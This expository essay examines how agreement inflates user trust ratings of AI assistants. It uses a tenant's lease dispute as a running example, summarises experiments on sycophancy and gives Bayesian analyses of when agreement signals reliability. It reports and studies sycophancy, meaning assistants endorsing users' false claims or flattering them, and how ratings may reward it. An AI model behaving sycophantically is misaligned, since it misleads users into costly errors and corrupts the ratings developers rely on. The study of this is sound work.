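# Separating perceived trustworthiness from agreement in user ratings of AI assistants

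## Trust, trustworthiness and agreement in user ratings

Developers and researchers learn much of what they know about AI assistants from user ratings. Users score an assistant on a scale or pick the better of two answers, and developers use the results to compare models and often to train them. But people tend to rate an assistant higher when it agrees with them. A high score may therefore reflect the assistant's reliability, the user's pleasure at being told they are right, or both, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone.

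Suppose a tenant moves out two months before his lease ends. He pastes the lease into two AI assistants and tells each that his landlord isn't allowed to keep his deposit. He is wrong, because clause 14 lets the landlord keep the deposit when a tenant leaves early, and such clauses are lawful where he lives. Assistant A tells him that he is right and should demand the money back. Assistant B quotes clause 14 and tells him that he has lost the deposit.

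He then gives A 5 out of 5 for trust. That rating could mean that he thinks A knows tenancy law, that A seemed to be on his side, that he is about to send an angry letter on its advice, or that he simply liked the answer. Researchers have separate names for most of these.

### What the 5 could be about

*Trustworthiness* is how reliable and honest the assistant actually is. On the deposit, A did badly and B did well, whatever the tenant thinks, though one answer is weak evidence about either of them. *Perceived trustworthiness* is the user's judgement of how reliable and honest the assistant is. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes how people form this judgement. Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from cues such as a published accuracy figure, a company's logo or the look of the interface. These cues range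 from good evidence to worthless. The paper gives a human-like manner as an example of a bad cue, because designers can give one to any system, capable or not. Agreement is also a cue, and it is difficult to deal with because it is sometimes good evidence.

One difficulty with their account is that it makes even actual trustworthiness relative to the standards of the person asking, so a diagnostic system with 85 per cent accuracy may be trustworthy for a novice but not for an expert who needs 95 per cent. Taken to an extreme, this would prove the tenant right about A if he wants an adviser that takes his side. The sensible response is to fix the standard before looking at the ratings. For a question about a deposit, the standard is reading the lease correctly and being honest about what is in it.

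*Trust* goes a step beyond judging someone trustworthy. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, expecting it to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control it. They were writing about colleagues and managers, but researchers on automation and AI have adopted the definition. The tenant could judge A quite trustworthy and still be unwilling to risk a court fee on it. Mayer and colleagues also hold that the question "do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" He might trust A to draft a letter but not to read a contract, and a rating of 5 alone doesn't show which task he had in mind.

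*Reliance* is acting on the advice. The tenant relies on A when he sends the letter because A told him to. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and conclude that a study which records only behaviour has not measured trust. Either can occur without the other. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much (a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer, say), and may also put high trust in a system that aligns with them without assessing its advice. Agreement also makes reliance hard to detect. If the tenant was already going to demand his deposit, his letter matches A's advice but doesn't show whether A influenced him. If he drops the claim after reading B's answer, B probably influenced him.

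A *quality rating* evaluates an answer, not the assistant that gave it. The tenant may find A's reply clear, complete and well organised even if it is wrong. *Satisfaction* is how content he is with the exchange. It can reasonably rise when A agrees with him, because good news is pleasant, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of how well A understands tenancy law.

Mayer and colleagues trace perceived trustworthiness to three grounds, and most later work keeps them in some form:

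- **Ability** is skill in the matter at hand. It is specific to a domain, so skill at drafting letters is no guarantee of skill at reading leases.
- **Benevolence** is the extent to which the other party seems to want to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive.
- **Integrity** is adherence to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable.

Goodwill is an odd thing to look for in software. When Lee and See adapted the model to automation in 2004, they used the terms performance, purpose and process instead.

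Agreement can raise a user's ratings of an assistant's benevolence, integrity and ability. The 1995 paper makes the link to benevolence with the example of an employee who credits a new supervisor with more goodwill because he thinks they share attitudes. The tenant may also credit A with integrity if he thinks its verdict is fair. Agreement affects perceived ability because the tenant is sure he is right, so he thinks A got the answer right and B got it wrong by citing clause 14. Rating B as less competent is then a reasonable inference from a false premise and involves no vanity. The three grounds can also vary independently. The tenant might decide that B knows the law but does not care about him, and a single trust score of 3 would hide that difference.

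### Agreement, warranted agreement and sycophancy

*Agreement* means that the assistant's answer endorses an opinion, plan or self-assessment the user expressed. Agreement is *warranted* when the user's claim is sound and *unwarranted* otherwise. *Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user whether or not it is warranted.

A single answer can agree with a user, but sycophancy is a tendency of the assistant that shows only over several answers. If the tenant had stayed to the end of his lease, A's reply would have been correct, and A might have been just as sycophantic. A better test would be to have the landlord paste in the same lease and claim the deposit for himself, then see whether A now sides with him.

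Researchers use the word "sycophancy" more loosely than this. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) documents the shifting terminology, noting that Lim and Lee replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two 2024 drafts of one paper. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as affirming the user at the expense of independent reasoning or needed correction, whether or not the answer is factually false. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) use the term "inappropriate agreement" and have an automated grader label how valid each claim is before it judges the reply. Neither 2026 paper treats agreement by itself as a fault.

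Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, cross agreement with correctness, which gives four cases. Applied to the deposit, they look like this:

| | The tenant is right about the lease | The tenant is wrong about the lease |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant agrees** | Warranted agreement | Unwarranted agreement (A's actual reply) |
| **Assistant disagrees** | Mistaken disagreement | Correct disagreement (B's actual reply) |

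People who worry about sycophancy tend to forget the bottom left cell, where the assistant disagrees with a user who is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this inappropriate pushback. An assistant that contradicts everybody is no more reliable than one that agrees with everybody. If the tenant had left on time and B had misread clause 14 and "corrected" him, B would have failed him as badly as A does in the original story.

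Vennemeyer and colleagues count agreement with a user's error as sycophancy only if the model gives the right answer when asked neutrally. A model that agrees with a user that 18 − 12 = 5 has deferred to the user if it answered 6 to the plain question, but not if it cannot subtract. Similarly, if A misread clause 14 and would have told anyone the same thing, A is unreliable but not sycophantic. The tenant's rating of 5 does not show which of these is the case.

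Tone is also separate from agreement. B could disagree completely but still be warm, by saying that it is sorry and that this is a lot of money to lose before quoting the clause. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied tone and agreement separately in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Their 804 participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or faulted their conduct, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement made people surer that they were in the right, but style had no significant effect on that judgement.

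An assistant can also praise a user without agreeing with him. "You have clearly read your lease with care, and clause 14 does let your landlord keep the deposit" flatters the tenant without conceding his point. Cheng and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which a user confesses "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you." The assistant has literally disagreed, but the user gets the validation he was probably hoping for. Omission can have a similar effect. Replies that these researchers meant to be neutral often seemed affirming to readers, and an assistant that drafts the tenant's demand letter without mentioning clause 14 has in practice endorsed his plan.

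Vennemeyer and colleagues found counterparts to these distinctions inside language models. They recorded a model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers as it processes text), averaged them over examples of a behaviour, and subtracted the average over examples without it. The difference is a direction associated with that behaviour. In the early layers, the directions for warranted and unwarranted agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25, the similarity was about 0.07. Praise had its own direction throughout. When the researchers added the direction for unwarranted agreement to the activations, the model endorsed more false claims, while its rates of warranted agreement and praise barely changed. They tested mainly on simple sums and facts, which are very different from a disputed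 deposit, but the separation also held in free-form conversations. Two replies that a user could not tell apart may therefore come from different processes, and a developer who trains a model not to flatter may leave its unwarranted agreement unchanged.

### Scales and votes

Ratings reach developers and researchers mainly in two forms. In the first, users fill in rating scales after a conversation. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds and then rate it. The preprint of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists four items for "performance trust" (whether the model is dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous) and six for "moral trust" (whether it is moral, truthful, considerate and genuine, and has integrity and goodwill). Participants also answered one question about answer quality and one about how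 likely they were to return. The model that took the user's side scored higher on all four measures, by 8 or 9 per cent on the two trust measures.

The second form is a vote between two answers. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a user of the public site types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models, chooses one, and only then sees which models wrote them. Under its earlier name, LMArena, the site explained that voters may also declare a tie or reject both replies. The votes feed a public ranking. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes.

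If the tenant had met A and B there, he would probably have voted for A, but he would have been choosing the reply he preferred, not rating his trust as he did when he gave his 5. His general readiness to trust, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a stable trait that differs between people, would matter less because he would be judging both replies. It matters a good deal on a scale, since one person's 5 is another's 3. But he would see an answer that agrees with him right beside one that does not, and the vote would not record the reason for his choice. Some projects combine features of both methods. Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, runs a leaderboard called HUMAINE in which more than 20,000 people have compared 27 models, with results for separate qualities.

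Scales and votes do share one weakness. The tenant gives his rating within minutes, before the landlord has written back.

### Four paths into a rating

The measurement problem is easier to see as a drawing. Each arrow means "influences".

```
reliability ------------------------------------> rating
     |                                            ^   ^
     | (if the user is right)                     |   |
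     +----------------> agreement ----------------+   |
                            ^                         |
sycophancy -----------------+                         |

|
tone -------------------------------------------------+
```

The top arrow shows the effect people hope for, in which the user notices that the assistant is reliable and rates it higher. This requires a user who can check the answer, as the tenant could have done by reading clause 14. The arrow from agreement to the rating is the *agreement effect*, the change in a rating that the assistant causes by agreeing with the user, all else equal. Tone has its own arrow, so if B was curt, that may explain part of its low score.

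Keeping "all else equal" is difficult, and so is choosing the *comparison condition*, the assistant against which researchers compare the agreeing one. In the live conversations that Cheng and colleagues studied, the comparison model had instructions to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The gap in trust they report is therefore between an assistant that endorsed the user's actions and one that condemned them. The gap might have been much smaller, or absent, if the comparison assistant had politely laid out both sides.

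In the remaining path, reliability affects ratings through agreement, because a reliable assistant agrees with users who are right. If nine in ten of users' claims are sound, an assistant that never errs will agree with nine in ten, and users who reward agreement will give it high ratings that it mostly deserves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make this point about the human votes that developers use for training. Where many of the users' claims are valid, the votes may favour validation because the claims are right. They add that a model could still learn simply that agreement is rewarded.

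The tenant is wrong, so whatever A gained in his rating by agreeing with him, it did not gain by being reliable. If he had stayed to the end of the lease, he would have been right. A would have written the same reply, and he would have felt the same relief and given the same 5, but A's answer would have deserved it. Unless he reads clause 14, his experience of the conversation is the same in both cases. An analyst who leaves the ratings alone will therefore reward A for agreeing when the tenant is wrong, but removing all effect of agreement would penalize A for agreeing when he is right.

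## How much agreement raises trust and quality ratings

Experiments can measure the effect of agreement because researchers randomly assign people to an agreeing assistant or a comparison assistant. The estimates range from about half a point on a five-point trust scale to zero, and a few are negative. Much of this variation comes from which comparison assistant the researchers chose.

### Against an assistant that opposes the user

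Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute from Reddit, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict of their own with a live model.

Participants rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality than the disagreeing ones, 6 to 8 per cent higher for performance trust and 6 to 9 per cent higher for moral trust. They also rated their likelihood of returning 13 per cent higher. In the live chats, agreement raised performance trust by 0.43 points and moral trust by 0.45 points on scales from 0 to 7, and quality by 0.46 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

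Other results from the same experiments help show how big half a point is. In one of the Reddit experiments, the researchers told some readers that a person had written a reply and others that an AI had written the same reply. The human label raised performance trust by 0.56 points and moral trust by 1.09, while agreement raised each by 0.68. So agreeing with the reader improved an adviser's perceived competence slightly more than the human label did, and its perceived morals rather less.

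Agreement also changed people's opinion of themselves much more than their opinion of the assistant. On a seven-point scale, their sense of being in the right rose by 1.03 points in the live chats and by 1.55 and 2.07 points in the Reddit experiments. This may explain some of the gain in trust, because people who have become surer they were right have a reason, in their own view, to think well of the assistant that told them so.

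In the live chats, the agreeing model endorsed users about as often as commercial models do, so its lead over the condemning model is more like an ordinary chatbot's lead over a hostile one than a flatterer's lead over a fair judge. Some of the 800 users were also presumably in the right, and a model that condemned them deserved a low score. The Reddit experiments avoid this second problem because the crowd had found every one of those people at fault. Participants in those experiments gave more trust to the reply that contradicted the crowd's verdict.

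Participants didn't seem to notice that the agreeing assistant was partial. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, a news release about the study, reports that participants called both kinds of assistant objective at the same rate. This rate appears to come from participants' written remarks, not a rating scale. Cheng and colleagues found that descriptions such as "objective" and "fair" were about as common for the agreeing model as for the other one. The wording of the replies may have made the partiality harder to notice, because models seldom told users outright that they were right. When one user admitted to pretending to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend, the model answered that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

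In political conversations, an assistant can be rated less fair simply because it disagrees with the user. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. Participants viewed chatbots that validated their political beliefs as unbiased and chatbots that challenged those beliefs as highly biased. They also preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose to use them more often.

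Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes three experiments. In the first, 1,083 people discussed gun control with GPT-4o. The chatbot was told to affirm their view, told to question it, or given no instructions, and a control group chatted about cats and dogs. The second experiment used the same design for abortion, immigration and healthcare, with GPT-5 and 1,019 people. The third, with 1,183 people, separated the effects of facts and validation. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the user's view, and others merely validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while validation was the main reason people enjoyed the chat. Users' enjoyment is therefore a poor guide to how far a conversation has changed their minds.

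### Against a neutral assistant

A neutral assistant is hard to build, partly because models tend to agree with users even without instructions to. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built one in two steps. GPT-4o first drafted a reply with no instructions about what stance to take, and a second pass removed any validating language. The agreeing assistant was instructed to support the user's views. Both assistants had the same instructions on tone, formatting and style.

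The researchers ran five studies with 3,075 people in all. In one of them, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the agreeing or the neutral assistant and then rated the support they had received. The results are in Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores:

| Kind of support | Advantage of the agreeing assistant (d) |
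|---|---|
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.73 |
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.54 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | 0.07, not significant |

If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.54 for feeling cared for means that the average person in the agreeing group gave a higher rating than about 70 per cent of the neutral group. The d of 0.07 for feeling informed means about 53 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

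None of the four is a trust score, so they can't be compared directly with the figures from Cheng and colleagues. Informational support is the closest to perceived ability, and it is the only one that agreement did not affect. It is also what people mostly want from an AI. In a separate study, 228 participants valued emotional and esteem support far more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued information about equally from either.

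Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try three unlabelled assistants, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging, for three turns each. Asked to pick one to continue with, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeing assistant, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. This choice resembles an arena vote, except that participants also gave their reasons. Those who chose the agreeing assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Participants seem to have distinguished between an assistant being pleasant to talk to and giving good advice when asked about each, but their choice alone would not have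 shown which they were rewarding.

The preference seems to last longer than a few days. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, some of whom used no AI, participants with the agreeing assistant consistently found their conversations more helpful than participants with the neutral one did. They also felt more understood, and that feeling grew over the twelve sessions. However, people may call a conversation helpful for its comfort as well as for its advice.

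Agreeing with users can lower their trust if the assistant also compliments them. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with an assistant that either adapted to their opinion or kept to a balanced view, in either a complimentary or a neutral tone. Adapting to the user's opinion raised trust and made the assistant seem more authentic when the tone was neutral, but lowered both when it was complimentary. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasant signal as sincere but begin to suspect a motive when several arrive together.

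There is weak evidence of the same pattern in the Reddit experiment in which Cheng and colleagues varied style. Agreement raised moral trust less when the reply was warm and human-like. The interaction was −0.57 points, almost as large as the 0.61-point effect they report for agreement, but its confidence interval runs from −1.14 nearly to zero. Both results come from comparisons among fairly small groups, and I'm more confident in their direction than their size.

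### Against the default assistant

Developers mostly need to know whether more agreement would raise ratings above those of their current assistant, which already agrees a good deal. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) gave 557 people a version of a classic puzzle about finding the hidden rule behind number sequences such as 2-4-6. An unmodified model inflated people's confidence and kept them from finding the rule about as much as a model explicitly instructed to be sycophantic.

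Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the default with assistants on either side of it. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, three of them by means of a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation):

- The *accuracy-first* persona judged claims on their merits and disagreed where appropriate, while staying respectful.
- The *default* had no special instructions.
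- The *mildly agreeable* persona looked for reasons to support the user and voiced criticism gently.
- The *strongly agreeable* persona put agreement ahead of the facts.

On three standard sets of questions, the default persona matched the user's stated opinion 72 to 80 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would be neutral. Naveed and Fain then tested the personas with a user who kept pushing a wrong answer. The accuracy-first persona ended with 82 per cent of its answers correct, the default with 60, the mildly agreeable one with 45 and the strongly agreeable one with 9. On general-knowledge questions without any pressure, all four scored 53 or 54 per cent, so the prompts changed how readily the personas gave way but had little effect on their knowledge.

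Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions with one of the personas: content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, the accuracy-first persona averaged 3.73 for trust and the default averaged 4.26. The adjusted gap was 0.52 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.78. The gaps for respect (0.78) and satisfaction (0.64) were larger. But neither agreeable persona scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

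The experiment had roughly fifty people per persona, so it could easily have missed a gain of a fifth of a point, and it rules out only a large benefit from extra agreement. It also doesn't show that people reject correct answers, because the policy questions had no correct answers and the participants never saw the accuracy tests.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had a large enough sample to detect much smaller differences. Its 1,510 participants each faced ten of thirty decisions, such as sharing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or working out a tax bill. For each decision, they first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed some decisions with a baseline chatbot and others with one whose prompt had an extra line telling it to help them feel confident in that leaning. The baseline was already sycophantic, since 62 per cent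 of the considerations it raised favoured the participant's leaning. The extra line raised this to 77 per cent.

Across about 10,000 conversations, the extra sycophancy lowered ratings of usefulness by 0.07 points and of enjoyment by 0.03, both on five-point scales. The researchers also asked people whether they wanted the same chatbot again, and gave a random few what they chose. The share who wanted it again fell by 1.5 percentage points, from about 65 per cent, though the evidence for that fall is weak (p < 0.10). These effects are tiny; by comparison, replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised usefulness ratings by 0.18 points. Still, the estimates are precise enough to rule out any real gain in usefulness or enjoyment from the extra sycophancy.

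Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have tuned their models to the amount of validation that users like. Another possibility is that the more sycophantic chatbot was slightly less useful. It gave people fewer reasons to reconsider, and on tasks with a correct answer it reduced their errors less than the baseline did, although that difference was not always significant. The lower usefulness rating would then be a fair judgement of the advice rather than a sign that people had tired of flattery.

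The same extra line had a much clearer effect on decisions than on ratings, which would have shown a developer almost no difference between the two chatbots. The baseline chatbot drew people away from their initial leanings, so those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. With the more sycophantic chatbot, this movement almost disappeared.

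### Why the results differ

An older experiment, Carro's *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), found a loss of trust. It had 100 people complete a task with the help of a language model. For one group, the model gave factually wrong answers that matched what the user seemed to believe. This group acted on the model's answers only 58 per cent of the time, and its stated trust had fallen by the end, while the control group's rose. The study is small and the model is old, but the result points in the opposite direction from Cheng and colleagues' finding.

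| Study | People | Compared with | Subject | Effect of agreement, or of more agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, Reddit disputes | 1,605 | Reply that faulted the user | Imagined personal dispute | Trust up 0.47 to 0.68 (0–7 scale); quality up 0.64 to 0.90 (1–7) |
| Cheng and colleagues, live chats | 800 | Model told to condemn the user's conduct | Own personal conflict | Trust up 0.43 to 0.45 (0–7); quality up 0.46 (1–7) |
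| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 | Chatbot that challenged the user | Politics | Seen as unbiased, the challenger as highly biased |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, ratings | 391 | Neutral assistant | Own personal situation | Emotional support up (d = 0.54); informational support unchanged |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice | 500 | Neutral and challenging assistants | Own personal situation | 54.6 per cent chose the agreeing one |
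| Sun and Wang | 224 | Balanced assistant | Self-driving cars | Trust up with a neutral tone, down with a complimentary one |
| Naveed and Fain | 200 | Default assistant | Policy questions | No significant change in trust, respect or satisfaction |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | Default-like assistant | Thirty varied decisions | Usefulness down 0.07, enjoyment down 0.03 (1–5) |
| Carro | 100 | Model without the sycophantic behaviour | Factual task | Trust down |

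The results in the table depend mostly on which assistant the agreeing one is compared with. Agreeing assistants are rated higher whenever the other assistant opposes the user, but no higher than a default assistant. When the other assistant is neutral or balanced, the result depends on the measure and the tone.

The *dose*, meaning how much the assistant agrees, is nearly the same explanation. A default assistant already agrees with users most of the time, so an experiment that starts from the default starts from a high dose. The simplest account that fits both is that ratings rise as an assistant moves from opposing its users to ordinary agreeableness, then level off and perhaps dip. Naveed and Fain's four personas follow that pattern within a single experiment. Yu and Rau tested five levels of validation and found that trust rose and then fell.

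Visible agreement by itself seems to do little harm to users' opinion of an assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues confirmed that their participants could tell the agreeing assistant was validating them, and it was still the most popular choice. Naveed and Fain's strongly agreeable persona was also easy to notice, and people gave it an average of 4.47 out of 5 for respect. The risk of losing trust is greater when an assistant pays compliments and also adapts its opinion to the user's, because it then looks insincere. Sun and Wang's result supports the idea that people withdraw trust when an assistant is obviously trying to please them.

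Subject matter is the least tested of the explanations. It makes sense that agreement would lower trust in an assistant when the user can find out that they were both wrong, and Carro's experiment fits this. The gains come mostly from personal disputes and politics, where nobody can look up the answer. But Carro's is the only experiment here built on factual errors, and it also differs from the others in its model, date and comparison. Conlon and Schwardmann included tasks with and without correct answers, but their main estimates for the ratings combine all thirty tasks. Being able to check an answer also makes no difference if the user doesn't do it, as with the tenant who had clause 14 in front of him.

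### What else changed along with agreement

None of these experiments isolates the agreement effect as defined earlier, with all else equal. Most varied agreement by prompting the model, and telling a model to oppose someone also changes its tone and the facts it brings up. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the accuracy-first persona expressed it.

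Ibrahim and colleagues came closer to isolating agreement by giving every assistant the same instructions on tone. But they edited only the neutral assistant's replies in a second pass, and the agreeing assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people. Sun and Wang varied tone separately from agreement, but a balanced reply about self-driving cars contains arguments that an agreeing reply leaves out. Rathje and colleagues separated facts from validation in their third experiment, though the validating chatbots still differed from the disagreeing ones in more than whether they agreed.

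These experiments don't show how much of the extra trust in an agreeing assistant was deserved, because none of them compared agreement with users who were right to agreement with users who were wrong. In the Reddit disputes, the crowd had always judged the user to be at fault, and in Carro's experiment the sycophantic answers were always false. The live conflicts and policy discussions had no agreed answer.

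## When agreement is evidence that a source is reliable

One possible view is that an agreeing assistant deserves none of the extra trust it gets, in which case evaluators should remove the effect of agreement from trust ratings altogether. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. A trust rating should reflect how reliable and honest the assistant is.
2. Agreeing with users raises the rating, at least in comparison with opposing them.
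3. The fact that an assistant agrees with a user is no evidence of its reliability.
4. If something raises a rating but is no evidence of what the rating should reflect, evaluators should remove its effect.

The main objection is only to the claim that agreement is no evidence of reliability. Someone who is usually right about a subject should expect good sources to agree with him more often than bad ones do. Similarly, a teacher can still use an answer sheet with a few mistakes to tell strong students from weak ones.

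### Agreement on yes/no questions

Suppose the tenant has a list of yes/no questions about his lease and writes down his own answers before he consults anyone. He is right with probability *p*. A source that hasn't seen his answers then works through the same list and is right with probability *r*. As there are only two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Neither has influenced the other, so the probabilities multiply:

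P(agree) = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

If the tenant is right 80 per cent of the time, a good source with r = 0.9 agrees with him on 0.72 + 0.02 = 74 per cent of questions, and a mediocre source with r = 0.6 agrees on 0.48 + 0.08 = 56 per cent. He doesn't know which source he has. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given evidence, each agreement should multiply his odds that the source is good by 0.74/0.56, or 1.32, and each disagreement by 0.26/0.44, or 0.59.

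One agreement is weak evidence. If he started at even odds, it raises the probability that the source is the good one from 50 per cent to 57. But the evidence accumulates, and a source that agrees with him on eight questions out of ten is about three times as likely to be the good one as not.

Rearranging the formula makes it clearer what this depends on:

P(agree) = ½ + ½(2p − 1)(2r − 1)

Each bracket is zero for someone who is right half the time. If p = 0.5, every source agrees with the tenant half the time, so agreement is not evidence of reliability. If he is wrong more often than right, agreement is evidence that a source is less reliable. At p = 0.3, the good source agrees with him on 34 per cent of questions and the mediocre one on 46 per cent.

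So the strength of agreement as evidence depends on the user's own knowledge, which he has to estimate himself. People often ask an assistant the questions they are least sure about, where p, their chance of being right, may be close to 0.5. A tenant who is guessing but thinks he is right 80 per cent of the time will multiply his odds that the assistant is reliable by 1.32 when he should leave them unchanged.

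### Adding a sycophant

Now add a third source, which agrees with the tenant 95 per cent of the time whatever the truth is. With p still at 0.8, the three compare as follows:

| | Good source | Mediocre source | Sycophant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the tenant | 74% | 56% | 95% |
| Chance he is right, after it agrees | 97% | 86% | 80% |
| Chance he is right, after it disagrees | 31% | 73% | 80% |
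| Correct overall | 90% | 60% | 77% |
| Correct when he is wrong | 90% | 60% | 5% |

The sycophant now has a 0.95 probability of agreeing with the tenant, compared with 0.74 for the good source, so agreement favours the sycophant. If the tenant began by thinking all three kinds of source equally likely, one agreement would leave the good source almost unchanged at 33 per cent and raise the sycophant to 42 per cent. After ten agreements in a row, the sycophant would be about twelve times as likely as the good source. A more knowledgeable tenant would have the same problem, because a source that is right 90 per cent of the time can never agree with anyone more than 90 per cent of the time.

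Disagreement is 5.2 times as likely from the good source as from the sycophant. A single disagreement, such as "no, clause 14 lets him keep it", is stronger evidence against sycophancy than several agreements are for it.

The sycophant is also correct 77 per cent of the time, more often than the mediocre source, because it repeats a tenant who is usually right. But its agreement is useless to him, since his chance of being right is 80 per cent both before he asks and after it agrees.

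### The independence condition

The original calculation fails for the sycophant because it assumed that the source forms its view independently of the user's, meaning that, for any given true answer, the source is as likely to be right when the user is right as when the user is wrong. The good source meets this condition because it is correct 90 per cent of the time whether the tenant is right or wrong. The sycophant does not, because it is correct 95 per cent of the time when the tenant is right and 5 per cent of the time when the tenant is wrong.

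The tenant's opinion and the assistant's may not be independent even if the assistant isn't sycophantic. He may have got his from the assistant earlier. Or he may have read an out-of-date guide to deposits that was also in the model's training data, so both repeat its error.

Partial dependence weakens the evidence but doesn't destroy it. Philosophers have argued over a similar case, in which a novice counts how many experts hold each view. Alvin Goldman thinks counting is often a mistake, partly because experts who merely follow one another add nothing. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the principle behind this argument is not true in general. The yes/no case gives Coady some support. Suppose a source defers to the tenant on half the questions and otherwise answers as the good source would. When it agrees, the chance that the tenant is right rises from 80 per cent to 87, compared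 with 97 per cent for a fully independent source.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a perfectly rational user to test whether someone who knows about sycophancy can allow for it. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion on a question with two possible answers. The chatbot then either reports a randomly chosen relevant fact or says whatever best supports her opinion.

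A user who assumed that the chatbot was impartial became 99 per cent sure of the wrong answer more often than she would have with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. When every reply was sycophantic, this happened half the time. A user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and estimated how sycophantic it was as she went along, was misled much less often. But she was still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10 and 50 per cent of replies were sycophantic. Above 50 per cent, the sycophancy became easy to spot and she stopped relying on the chatbot.

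Limiting the chatbot to true statements did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. It misled a wary user more than a chatbot that made things up did. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because selective truths make sycophancy harder to detect. Real people are unlikely to do better than an ideal reasoner, so warning users will help most against the most obvious flattery.

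A further problem arises when people judge a source by beliefs that it helped to form. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) compares simulated agents who revise their trust in a source according to their current beliefs with agents whose trust never changes. Over ten pieces of evidence, the two groups did about equally well, though the agents who revised their trust did slightly worse when the source was very reliable. The order of the evidence matters because an agent who happens to receive a few misleading reports first will come to distrust the accurate ones that follow. Agreement can therefore be evidence of reliability but still be of little practical use to someone with only a few observations.

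### Sources that slant towards their audience

Sources can start agreeing with users too much even when users don't enjoy flattery. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), readers want only the truth, but news firms still slant their reports because they want to look accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of a newspaper that reports a successful cold-fusion experiment. A reader who thinks cold fusion very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper has poor information, so the newspaper has a reason to hold back the story even if its editors believe it.

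In their model, a firm reports on a question with two possible answers. A high-quality firm always learns the truth and reports it. A normal firm gets a signal that is usually, but not always, right, and it may misreport it. Readers can't tell which kind of firm they are reading.

Suppose readers are 70 per cent sure of one answer, and their confidence is justified. A high-quality firm is always correct, so it gives the readers' favoured answer 70 per cent of the time. A normal firm's signal is correct 80 per cent of the time, so if it reports honestly it gives that answer only 62 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), because some of its errors contradict readers who were right. Readers are therefore correct to treat agreement as a sign of quality, and the normal firm can improve its reputation by agreeing more.

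If readers never find out the truth, the normal firm misreports some of the findings that contradict their beliefs. For the most informative of several possible equilibria, Gentzkow and Shapiro give the share as (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π], where θ is the readers' confidence and π the accuracy of the signal. With the numbers above, the share is 21 per cent, which raises the firm's rate of agreement from 62 to 70 per cent.

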